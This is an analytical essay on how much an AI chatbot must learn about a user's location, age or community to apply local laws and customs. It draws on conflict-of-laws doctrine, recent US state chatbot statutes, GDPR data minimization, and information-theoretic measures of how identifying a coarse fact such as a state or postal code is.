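# How much an AI system must learn about its users to apply local and community norms

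## What an AI system needs to know before it can apply a local norm

Many laws and customs apply only to some people. A *location-keyed norm* applies only to people who are in a certain place or live there. A speed limit, for example, binds whoever is driving on that road. A *community-keyed norm* applies only to members of a certain community, such as a religious one. Jewish dietary law binds observant Jews in Buenos Aires as much as in Jerusalem. An AI system such as ChatGPT serves people who live under many such norms, and if it assumes the wrong place or community, it can give a wrong answer to a user who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit or what to serve at a wedding. To apply either kind of norm, the system must first establish a fact about the user, which reduces the user's privacy somewhat.

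### Connecting factors

Courts have long faced this problem in cases with ties to more than one country. They decide whose law governs by applying private international law, which English-speaking lawyers often call conflict of laws. Each of its rules depends on a particular fact about the person or the event, which lawyers call the *connecting factor*.

Which country's law applies to a person depends on the legal question. A German retiree who lives in Spain and drives to Portugal for a weekend must obey Portuguese speed limits because she is there. If she died on the trip, Spanish law would ordinarily govern her inheritance, because the EU's Succession Regulation applies the law of the country of habitual residence. German law would govern instead if she had chosen it in her will, since the regulation lets people choose the law of their nationality.

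| Connecting factor | What it means | Facts that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Where the person is at this moment | The position of a device, or the person's statement |
| Habitual residence | The place where a person's life is in fact centered, judged from many circumstances together | Length and regularity of stays, home, work, school, family |
| Domicile | In common-law countries, the permanent home: a person takes it from a parent at birth and can replace it by settling elsewhere for good | A parent's domicile, later residence, evidence of the intention to stay |
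| Nationality | Citizenship of a state | A passport or an entry in a civil register |
| Community membership | Belonging to a religious, ethnic, Indigenous or other group with norms of its own | Registration, descent, practice, recognition by the community, the person's own word |
| Choice of law | The law that the person has picked | A clause in a contract or will, or another express statement |

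These factors differ in how much a system must know about a person's life. Presence requires a single location reading, which goes out of date when the person travels. Nationality requires one documented fact, or two for a dual national. Habitual residence requires a history of where the person has lived. In inheritance cases, the EU regulation directs authorities to consider how long and how regularly a person stayed in a country, and why.

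Domicile requires even more, because it also depends on what the person intends. In *Winans v Attorney-General* (1904), the House of Lords had to decide whether an American who had lived mainly in England for 37 years had ever meant to stay. The judges considered his dislike of England and his scheme for a fleet of ships based in Baltimore, and concluded that the Crown had not proved that he had. A chatbot would need similar evidence to establish a user's domicile.

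Letting users choose which norm applies requires the least information from them, because the system relies only on their stated preference. But their choice has the least effect where a norm exists to protect someone. EU contract law lets a trader and a consumer agree on the governing law, but if the trader does business in the consumer's home country, the agreement cannot remove that country's mandatory protections. Similarly, a teenager who picks a different state from a menu presumably keeps their own state's protection.

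### Chatbot laws that change at the state line

In the United States the connecting factor has become an engineering matter, because individual states have begun to regulate chatbots. Five states passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data policy. The Forum's count had reached 15 states by 16 July 2026, according to KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), an article produced by Wysa, which sells a mental-health chatbot. In late August the Forum's running list, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), still showed 15 states, with 16 laws because New York had passed two.

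California added a statute in September and New York added another on 28 October, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, carried by Boston 25 News. Both states were already on the list, so the total remains 15 states. More laws may follow. The November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year, up from 98 in 34 states in August.

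Other lawyers count the states differently. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 in June. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed 12 in September, counting only laws on "companion" chatbots, which in most of these states means humanlike systems that keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. That list omits Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which are on the Forum's. The difference matters to providers because the states also disagree about which chatbots to cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so their laws could apply to a general assistant that a neighboring state's law does not cover.

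All 12 companion laws require the provider to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Their other requirements differ. According to Gluck and Fryc's list, minors must get a notice every hour in Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington, and every three hours in states including California, Colorado, Idaho and Rhode Island. Maine and Utah require disclosure but set no such interval. Some states add parental controls. Tobey and colleagues found that only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force at the start of September, with the other nine due to take effect in 2027.

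KESQ illustrates the result with a 17-year-old whose chatbot may have to issue hourly reminders in one state, but who may have no chatbot-specific protection in another. The article says at one point that protections depend on where people live, and at another that they depend on which state people are in. For someone traveling out of state, those are different places. New York's October law protects minors "in the state of New York", according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Read literally, that covers a New Jersey teenager on a school trip to Manhattan, but it is much less clear whether it covers a New York teenager at a summer camp in Vermont.

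A user's location also determines what the provider must find out about the user's age. Most of the companion laws protect minors only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is one. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that the user reaches sexually explicit features. New York's new law, in force from 1 January 2027, requires age assurance, which means using some method to establish a user's age or age range. A provider that places a user in the wrong state may therefore collect evidence of age that the law doesn't require, or fail to collect evidence that it does.

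The New York law also bars a chatbot from drawing on what a minor disclosed about health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. To apply this privacy rule only to the people it covers, a provider must first learn whether each user is a minor and whether New York law applies to them. The state attorney general can sue over mistakes, and the penalties could include damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data.

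### How developers and researchers have approached it

Developers have their own reasons to adapt to local norms. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes how the company plans to fit ChatGPT to local languages, laws and cultural norms. It reports that governments want AI systems they can help build, and that translation alone does not satisfy them. A pilot version for students in Estonia follows local curricula and teaching methods.

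OpenAI also bars localized versions of ChatGPT from enabling severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It allows localization to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. When the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the content itself. It must also label any additions.

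These limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave. It sorts instructions into levels of authority, and in the October 2025 version localization cannot override anything above the lowest level, the "guideline", except for legal compliance. Because of this exception, misjudging which country's law applies to a user is worse than misjudging the user's culture, which mostly affects tone and defaults. A mistake about the law may lead ChatGPT to withhold something the user had a right to read, or to supply something the local law forbids.

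OpenAI did not explain in its statement how ChatGPT would establish where a user is. In the Estonian pilot, the deployment probably establishes the country, since ChatGPT Edu is a product for educational institutions and a school's country is known. When a member of the public opens the consumer product, there is no institution to indicate the user's country.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of designing AI systems to follow the law, including laws that currently bind only humans. One design decision it covers is which jurisdiction's law a system should follow. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, where the user is, and where anyone else affected by its actions is. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should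 choose.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could identify the relevant jurisdiction from real-time geolocation, information associated with the user or the deployer, or agreements that name the governing law. The system could then query a regularly updated store of each jurisdiction's rules, or use rules that its operator has written into its standing instructions. They also call for tests of how accurately systems identify the jurisdiction, which is a separate skill from knowing its law. In their view, a well-aligned system that has identified the right jurisdiction would still not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery.

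The candidates on this list require very different amounts of information about users. A developer already knows where its own servers and offices are. It has to learn something about a private person only when the rule depends on the user or on someone else the system's actions affect. Many local norms do depend on people. For example, a New York law for minors would protect few of them if it applied according to the location of servers in Virginia. The location of third parties is even harder to learn, because someone who receives an AI-written message has usually told the system nothing and agreed to nothing. Kolt and colleagues list live geolocation beside contract terms without comparing how much each would intrude on privacy.

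### What the fact costs the user

European law sets an explicit test for how much a provider may learn. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Under this principle, called *data minimization*, the data a provider may use depends on that purpose.

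Suppose a user in Lyon asks how old one must be to buy wine. The system needs to know the country, because the age is 18 in France and 16 in Germany, but it does not need to know the city. Knowing only that the user is somewhere in Europe is not enough. The data minimization principle requires data to be adequate as well as limited to what is necessary, so it does not excuse a provider that learns too little and then applies the wrong rule. Gluck and Fryc track similar provisions in some American chatbot bills, which limit providers to the data necessary for the service the user requested.

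Article 9 of the GDPR protects some personal data more strictly than the rest by forbidding anyone to process them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these *special category data*.

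Community membership often falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not list location, residence or nationality. A norm that depends on community membership is therefore at a legal disadvantage compared with one that depends on location. However, a sufficiently precise location record can reveal the same sensitive information if it places a phone at a mosque every Friday or at a cancer clinic every other Tuesday.

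Minimization limits how much a provider collects, but the harm to a user also depends on where the information goes afterwards. The most useful account of this comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information, and terms on which it passes, such as confidence, sale or legal compulsion. Whether the combination is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. A patient loses no privacy by telling her doctor about a pregnancy, but she does if the doctor tells her employer. Similarly, a user who mentions Ohio to get its rule on deposits loses no privacy when the chatbot uses the fact for that purpose.

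Her account relies on settings with established norms, and chatbots have few such norms. People use the same chatbot to find recipes and to seek help when they are in distress. KESQ cites a finding by KFF, a health-policy research organization, that one in six US adults had used an AI tool in the previous year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. It is unsettled whether a clinic's norms or a search engine's apply to such a conversation, and a location or religion stored with it reveals more about the user than it would alone.

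Establishing a connecting factor thus puts the user's privacy at risk by exposing the fact to others. The provider can keep it and combine it with the user's conversations. Third parties may receive it, including firms that look up locations or check ages for the provider. Governments can demand records, and they may be the recipients that matter most for a user who belongs to a persecuted minority or asks about something that is a crime where they are. Thieves can take whatever is stored. A log entry that is harmless to one user can endanger another, and the provider seldom knows which users are at risk.

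To give KESQ's 17-year-old the right reminders, a chatbot needs to know which state's law applies and that the user is under 18. It doesn't need a name, street or date of birth, although several common ways of establishing those two facts also reveal these details. Anyone who builds or judges such a system has to work out how little it can learn about its users and still apply the right norm.

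## Deciding whether the fact is needed, and how finely

A provider should check whether it needs to know a user's state or age before working out how to learn it. Some questions have the same answer everywhere. For others, the provider can treat everyone the same way, or let the user or the setting provide the location. If neither works, it can group places that share a rule and ask only which group the user's location is in.

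European law already requires a similar check. In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online and made every customer pick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company wanted the title to address customers in its messages. The Court held that a contract for a rail journey did not require the title, since the company could use a form of address that suits everyone.

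### Does the answer change with the place?

*Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI models to learn to recognize which questions depend on place, and notes that the speed of light does not. A system can check this without any data about the user by looking up the answer for a range of places. If the answers are all the same, it can reply at once.

Some providers skip this check and put the user's location into the hidden instructions for every conversation. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects requests that have nothing to do with place. They gave five models 100 open-ended prompts, paired each prompt with 193 countries, and counted how often the reply referred to the country supplied. One model, asked for a metaphor about time, wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. Llama 3.1-8B,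 a small open model from Meta, referred to the country in 0.04% of replies when it had no location, and in 31.7% when the location appeared in both the hidden instructions and a user profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16.0% of replies with the profile alone and 3.8% with the instructions alone.

Even when the location was given only as "Unknown", Llama's rate was 2.86%, and some replies treated Unknown as a real place. The experiment's instructions also told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references, but the profile alone, without that advice, still produced a rate of 22.3% for Llama. Although a stray mention of Kiribati does little harm, a system that fetches the location only when a question calls for it protects privacy and gives better answers to other questions.

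The opposite mistake is to overlook that the answer depends on location. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance. The prompts named no country. A bilingual reader recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies described. When told to give a single answer, the models described American rules in 74.5% of their English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese replies.

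Without that demand, the models chose a single country's rules less often. The four American models described US rules in 29.2% of their English replies, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. The prompts were bare phrases. Real questions often contain more clues, so they might lead to fewer wrong guesses. But a system that never asks where its user is may still assume a location, and a Chinese speaker in Toronto could get Beijing's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that the system either ask for the location or say at the start which country's rules it is describing.

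### Routes that need no personal fact

When the answer does vary, a provider can follow the strictest rule everywhere, as long as obeying it also means obeying the looser ones. If one state requires a notice every three hours and another requires it every hour, an hourly notice satisfies both. This approach doesn't work when a user asks what the local rule is. Telling a 17-year-old in Munich that wine buyers must be 18 would be wrong, because the minimum age there is 16.

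Applying the strictest rule to everyone can also require more personal information than it avoids collecting. New York's new chatbot law requires age assurance, so a provider that applied it nationwide would collect evidence of age from users in states that don't require any. Applying the strictest content restrictions everywhere would do more harm, because a company that withheld anything that any country forbids would extend the most repressive country's censorship to all its users.

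An AI system can also state the main variants of a rule. "You must be 18 in France and 16 in Germany" takes one line and requires no knowledge of the user. Janowicz and colleagues argue that this fails for harder questions, such as those about pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. Depending on the country and the period, it has been available over the counter, available only on prescription, or illegal, and sports authorities have monitored or banned it. American states have also differed over how shops may sell it and how much a customer may buy at once. A complete answer would take pages of legal text, which people use chatbots largely to avoid reading.

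Their argument against a complete list is convincing, but it is weaker against a short one. An AI system can give the two or three most common rules and invite the user to name a place if more detail would help. It should at least say that the rules vary. When Janowicz and colleagues looked at several AI systems in June 2025, some gave only an American answer about pseudoephedrine, and none mentioned the problem for athletes.

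The user can also name the place in the question. Someone who asks how long an Ohio landlord has to return a deposit has told the system everything it needs, whether they live in Ohio, own a flat there or are writing a novel. The provider may guess that the user is from Ohio, but it has no reason to record the guess. Users who leave the place out have to answer a follow-up question, and Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions of this kind could burden newcomers who don't yet know the local institutions. Naming the place also doesn't help with duties that bind the provider whether or not the user asks anything, such as a duty to show reminders.

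Some norms apply to a service or venue rather than to a person. A kosher restaurant's ordering assistant can apply the kitchen's rules to every diner without asking who is Jewish. An assistant that helps someone write a post for an online forum needs the forum's rules, which are the same for everyone who posts there.

Some legislators draft laws this way. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) regulates "AI companions", but its definition leaves out narrow educational tools that schools use for set parts of the curriculum and video game chatbots that can talk only about the game. The makers of these products are exempt from the companion rules without having to learn a pupil's or player's age.

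In exchange, they must limit the product. For example, the game chatbot must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A venue's norm may also be wrong for some of the people there, such as a diner who keeps a stricter standard than the restaurant. The venue can also reveal personal information, since regular orders from a kosher restaurant suggest the customer's religion.

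### Connecticut's reminder interval

Under the same Connecticut act, a provider's choice of design can remove the need to know a user's age. From 1 January 2027, if a companion chatbot could lead a reasonable person to believe that it is human, its operator must tell users that it is not. The operator may use a written notice that stays visible throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use, at least hourly for users under 18 and at least every three hours for adults. These duties protect anyone who uses the companion for personal purposes within the state.

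An operator that wants to give each person exactly the required notice must know both the user's state and whether the user is a minor. Other designs need less:

| Design | Needs the state? | Needs the age? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact interval for each user | Yes | Yes | Evidence of both facts, and violations when either is wrong |
| Hourly for everyone in Connecticut | Yes | No | Extra interruptions for Connecticut adults |
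| Hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults, in every state | No | Yes | Evidence of age from users in all states |
| Hourly for everyone, everywhere | No | No | Extra interruptions for most users |
| A notice that is always visible, everywhere | No | No | Space on the screen, and a constant reminder |

If everyone gets hourly reminders, an adult who talks to the companion for three hours sees three reminders after the opening notice instead of one. That is annoying, but no user has to prove their location or age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* predicts that the hourly interval could become the practical default if operators treat everyone alike.

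The act's wording gives them a further reason to do so. Its ban on romantic or sexually explicit conversations with minors applies only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18. The clause on hourly reminders has no such condition. An operator that shows reminders every three hours to users it believes are adults may therefore break the law whenever one of them is a teenager.

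The harm may go beyond annoyance. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argued in February 2026 that mandatory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they accept that reminders can help in some settings. But if they are right, a lonely adult in a state with no reminder law would be worse off under hourly reminders. The always-visible notice would not solve this, because they also criticize constant reminders.

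A uniform design must also satisfy every state's requirements. California requires that the notice shown to minors every three hours suggest taking a break, so a fixed statement that the chatbot is not human would not be enough. An hourly message that includes the suggestion would meet both requirements.

Treating all users alike is much less attractive for Connecticut's ban on romantic conversations with minors. To obey the ban without considering age, an operator would have to end these conversations for adults too, and some adults use the product mainly for them. The provider should therefore test each duty separately, because it may need the user's age for one and not for another.

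### Asking only for the rule group

If none of these routes is acceptable, the system needs a fact about the user, but often one less specific than the exact place. It needs to know only the user's *rule group*, which is all the places or communities for which a given rule gives the same answer. If a(q, g) is the answer to question q in place g, then places g and h are in the same rule group when a(q, g) = a(q, h).

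Some states require hourly reminders for minors, some require them every three hours (including Oregon, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026)), and some set no interval. To find out whether the hourly interval applies, an operator could ask a teenager, "Are you in Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii or Washington?" If the teenager says yes, the operator still doesn't know which of the four it is. Alternatively, the user's device could do the lookup and send only the word "hourly".

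The groups are different for adults, because Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require a notice only every three hours. The groups change with the question, so a provider that asks about many rules may be able to combine the answers and work out the user's state.

Groups also change when the law does. Before 2022, Oregon and Mississippi were the only states that required a prescription for pseudoephedrine statewide, so the right answer depended on the user's state. Both have since dropped the requirement, so the whole country is now one group on that question. A provider that had stored "prescription required" for an Oregon user would have had to ask again after the change. Storing "Oregon" would have avoided this, but it reveals more about the user. Storing the group makes most sense for rules that seldom change.

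The same method works for communities. An assistant planning a dinner can ask whether any guest avoids pork or alcohol without asking about anyone's religion. Muslims, Jews, Seventh-day Adventists and people who dislike pork may all say they avoid it. That answer can still hint at a guest's faith, but it reveals less than a record of the faith itself. It is also more useful to the cook, because members of one religion don't all follow the same diet.

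### Measuring how well an answer fits a place

Rule groups are easy to draw when the law sets an age or an interval. Customs vary more gradually, and several answers may be appropriate in one place. Janowicz and colleagues propose a measure for such cases, which they call geo-alignment. Let q be a question and g a geographic context, meaning a place at a certain time. L(·|q, g) is the distribution of locally appropriate answers, and S(·|q, g) is the distribution of answers that the system gives. The system is geo-aligned if, for every q and every g,

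D(L(·|q, g), S(·|q, g)) < ε

where D measures how much the two distributions differ and ε is the largest acceptable difference.

They illustrate this with the question "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?" in the United States. All the probabilities are invented:

| Answer | Locally appropriate | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| Requires a prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
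| Careful with doping | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from the appropriate distribution | | 0.771 | 0.029 |

The last row gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each answer, one divides the appropriate probability by the system's, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies it by the appropriate probability. The divergence is the sum of the results. System 1 has a high divergence because it almost never mentions a prescription. That answer alone contributes 0.15 × ln(150), or about 0.75. System 2 mentions prescriptions and doping slightly too often, which raises its divergence only a little.

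The result depends heavily on the size of the place g. Suppose the user is in a state that requires no prescription, and the appropriate probabilities there are 0.95 for the ID answer, zero for the prescription answer and 0.05 for the doping warning. If the two systems know only the country, they answer as before, but System 1's divergence falls to about 0.15 and System 2's rises to about 0.26. System 1, which looked much worse for the country, is now the better system. A mixture of answers that represents a country well can mislead the people in most of its states.

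Janowicz and colleagues recognize that the appropriate distribution is hard to estimate where regions have vague boundaries or little data. Their definition doesn't specify how small the places should be. A system could satisfy it better by learning each user's location more precisely, but they note that extra context has drawbacks that are "currently not well understood". A provider has to weigh those drawbacks against the benefit when deciding how much to learn.

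### When a finer fact is worth learning

A system should learn a more specific fact about a user only if doing so reduces the expected harm from applying the wrong norm by more than it increases the loss of privacy. The expected harm is the chance of applying the wrong norm multiplied by the damage this would do.

The rule adapts a formula from *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (Krause and Horvitz, 2014), a study of which personal facts a search engine should use. The formula selects the set of facts A that maximizes U(A) − λC(A), where U(A) is how much the facts improve the service, C(A) is the loss of privacy from using them, and λ is the weight given to privacy. Krause and Horvitz measured U by how much the facts reduced uncertainty about which page the searcher wanted. Their measure of C combined how sensitive each fact was with how easily someone could identify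 the searcher from the whole set.

Krause and Horvitz expected each new fact about a searcher to improve the service less than the one before and to reduce privacy more. Learning the searcher's gender halves the number of people they could be. That hardly matters when there are a billion candidates, but it identifies the searcher when there are only two.

To apply the rule to a local norm, suppose an American tenant asks how long the landlord has to return a deposit. State laws differ, and a few cities, including Chicago, have their own deposit rules. In the illustrative numbers below, a wrong answer does 10 points of harm, and loss of privacy is measured in the same points.

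| What the system learns | Chance of a wrong rule | Expected harm | Privacy cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Country | 40% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| State | 3% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| City | 2% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Knowing the user's state as well as their country reduces the expected harm by 3.7 points and adds only 0.6 points of privacy loss, so the system should ask for the state. Knowing the city too would reduce the harm by only another 0.1 points and add 1.7 points of privacy loss, so the system should not ask for it. It can mention that some cities have their own rules, which helps tenants in Chicago without asking anyone for their city.

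In this example, learning the state adds more benefit than learning the country did, so benefits don't diminish as expected. That expectation rests on Krause and Guestrin's 2005 proof that benefits diminish when the facts are independent of each other once the user's goal is known. A country and a state within it are not independent in this way, and knowing the country may be of little use until the system also knows the state. A provider should therefore compare the totals for all levels, because if it stops at the first level that isn't worth learning, it may miss a finer one that is.

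Options that need no personal fact belong in the same comparison. Suppose a short table of deadlines by state has an expected harm of 1.0, because some tenants will misread it, and the effort of reading it adds 0.5. Its total of 1.5 is slightly worse than asking for the state. But for a user who would be in danger if a record of their location leaked, privacy might deserve eight times the weight. The totals for asking for nothing, the country, the state and the city would then be 6.0, 5.6, 6.7 and 20.2, and the table, still at 1.5, would be by far the best choice.

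A provider rarely knows which users are in danger, but it knows what they are asking about. So it can give privacy more weight in every conversation about abortion or asylum, for example, than in conversations about deposits.

The privacy column is the hardest to fill in. Krause and Horvitz surveyed 1,451 people, recruited through Microsoft, about sharing facts with a search engine. For every fact in the question, more than half said they would share it if this doubled the engine's performance. Respondents also cared strongly about how precisely they shared their location, from region down to street address. But Krause and Horvitz told them the engine would use the information for one query and then discard it. People might demand more in return from a chatbot that keeps their location alongside their conversations.

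Even when the total is favorable, the EU's data minimization principle rules out learning the finer fact if a less intrusive method would serve the purpose equally well.

### Fixed and flexible connecting factors

These calculations treat each finer level as a single fact with a known cost. This is realistic when the connecting factor is physical presence. To decide whether someone is using a companion chatbot in Connecticut, the operator only needs to know whether the person is in the state at the time of use, and no other detail of the person's life affects the answer.

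Residence requires more information, and the same Connecticut act uses it for a different purpose. Since 1 October 2026, anyone who sells AI subscriptions to the state's residents has had to give them written notice of the key terms. This includes residents on holiday in Florida, so a single location reading could give the wrong result. Tax authorities in many countries determine residence more mechanically by counting days, often with a threshold of 183 in a year. The count has a definite end, but it requires a record of a whole year's travel.

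Habitual residence has no such end. In *A* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice explained how to determine it for children whose family had moved from Finland to Sweden and then returned to Finland, where they lived in caravans and the children didn't go to school. The Court told national judges to look for some degree of integration in a social and family environment, and to consider the length, regularity, conditions and reasons of the stay, the family's reasons for moving, and the children's nationality, schooling, languages and relationships. It also said a parent's intention to settle could matter if the parent had taken steps such as renting a home.

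The list is open-ended, and no single item decides the result. A judge who knows where a child sleeps may still need to know what language the child speaks and why the family moved. Any further detail could change the result, so data minimization provides no obvious point to stop collecting.

An adult's habitual residence can be just as hard to determine. In *IB v FA* (2021), a Frenchman who worked in Paris during the week and had his family home in Ireland asked a French court for a divorce. The Court of Justice held that a spouse can have only one habitual residence at a time, even if he divides his life between two countries. Habitual residence depends on a sufficiently stable presence and on where he intends to have the center of his interests. A complete record of his phone's location would have shown how he divided his week, but it could not have established his intention.

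Tests of "closest connection" are even more open. The EU's Succession Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the deceased habitually resided, but it applies another country's law if the deceased was manifestly more closely connected with that country. A court that has already examined the evidence on residence may therefore also have to consider the person's other ties.

A chatbot should not try to imitate this inquiry. If a user asks which country's law will govern her estate, it can explain what courts consider and let her apply the test herself, without disclosing the facts. If the chatbot needs the answer to choose a rule, it can ask which country she lives in. If she has one home, a job nearby and no plans to leave, her answer will almost always match a court's. If she divides the week between Paris and Ireland, the chatbot can give both countries' rules and say that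 a court might have to choose between them.

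## Measuring what a coarse fact still gives away

The tenant's deposit example used invented numbers for the loss of privacy. A provider can calculate part of that loss by measuring how far a fact narrows down who the user might be. The result shows how much protection a *coarse fact* offers. A coarse fact is one that a system deliberately establishes only to a stated level of detail, such as the user's country but not their city.

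### Counting in bits

Suppose an observer knows that someone is one of N people, and then learns a fact that is true of only n of them. The identifying information in that fact, measured in bits, is

I = log2(N / n)

Each bit halves the number of candidates, so ten bits divide it by about a thousand. EFF, an American digital-rights organization, illustrates the formula with birthdays. About one person in 365 was born on 2 January, so learning that someone has that birthday reveals about 8.5 bits. The n people who still fit are the user's *anonymity set*, because the observer cannot tell them apart.

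The table below applies the formula to a resident of Hartford, Connecticut, using 2020 populations and an invented postal district of 10,000 people.

| What the observer learns | People who fit | Bits, if the user could be anyone in the world | Bits, if the observer already knows the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (United States) | 331 million | 4.6 | 0 |
| State (Connecticut) | 3.6 million | 11.1 | 6.5 |
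| City (Hartford) | 121,000 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Postal district | 10,000 | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| The person's identity | 1 | 32.9 | 28.3 |

The name of a geographic level, such as "country" or "state", is a poor guide to how much privacy it protects. Iceland had about 364,000 people in 2020, so learning that someone lives there reveals 14.4 bits of identifying information, more than learning that someone lives in Connecticut. Storing only the country therefore protects Icelandic users less than storing the state protects most Americans.

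The anonymity set also shrinks if the observer knows who uses the service. If a chatbot has 5,000 American users, distributed across the states in proportion to population, about 54 of them live in Connecticut. Learning that a user lives there still provides 6.5 bits of information, but it leaves 54 candidates instead of 3.6 million. A small provider should therefore count its own users before it treats a fact as coarse.

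### A yes/no question about one small state

Connecticut has about 1.1% of the US population. Suppose it alone has a certain rule, and a chatbot asks its American users only whether they are in Connecticut. A "no" reveals almost nothing, about 0.016 bits, because it is true of nearly everyone. A "yes" reveals log2(1/0.011), or about 6.5 bits. The average over all users is

0.011 × 6.5 + 0.989 × 0.016 ≈ 0.09 bits

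Users reveal only 0.09 bits on average by answering the question, and it is harmless for 99 in 100 of them. The others reveal exactly as much as if the chatbot had asked them to name their state. Asking for a coarse fact protects members of small groups least, and they are often the people the special rule is for.

The average can even point the wrong way. The hourly reminders for minors put Connecticut in a rule group with Georgia, Hawaii and Washington, which together have about 7.1% of the population:

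| Question | Bits from a "yes" | Bits from a "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you in Connecticut? | 6.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Are you in Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii or Washington? | 3.8 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The second question is four times as intrusive on average, but it reveals much less about anyone who answers yes. A teenager in Hawaii would reveal 7.8 bits by naming the state but only 3.8 by naming the group. A provider should therefore consider both the average and the smallest group an answer could place someone in.

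Under one of the standards in American health-privacy law for removing identities from medical records, a hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code (the US postal code) if at least 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The mathematician John D. Cook calculates that the three digits reveal about 9.2 bits of information on average. He estimates that the 20,000-person minimum limits the most they can reveal to about 14 bits.

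### How coarse facts combine

Bits from separate facts add up only when the facts are independent. Otherwise, the second fact contributes only what the first left open:

I(A and B) = I(A) + I(B, given A)

As EFF points out, a star sign reveals nothing new about someone whose birthday is already known. Similarly, a system that knows a user is in Hartford learns nothing more from being told the user is in Connecticut. Together, the city and state give 11.4 bits, not the 17.9 that adding their separate values would give.

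Age is nearly independent of state. About one Connecticut resident in five is under 18, so learning that a user there is a minor adds about 2.3 bits and leaves roughly 700,000 candidates. A full date of birth would give a chatbot nearly 15 bits, assuming ages are spread evenly over 80 years. State, date of birth and sex together reduce the anonymity set to about 60 people in Connecticut and about 10 in Wyoming.

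Answers about rule groups combine in the same way. A teenager in Hawaii who says yes to the four-state question has revealed 3.8 bits. If a later question concerns a rule that separates Hawaii from the other three, the answer adds the remaining 4 bits and identifies the state.

### Postal code, sex and date of birth

The best-known measurement of such combinations is *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate how many Americans had a combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth that nobody else shared. For each ZIP code and age band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and date of birth. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 2 sexes × 365 days × 6 years, or 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents in that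 band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none.

By this method, 87.1% of the population was likely to be unique. Replacing the ZIP code with the county reduced the figure to 18.1%.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and found 63.3% for ZIP codes and 14.8% for counties. With the 1990 data he got 61% for ZIP codes, lower than Sweeney's figure. He could not explain the difference because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected that the 1990 census gave ages too coarsely at ZIP code level.

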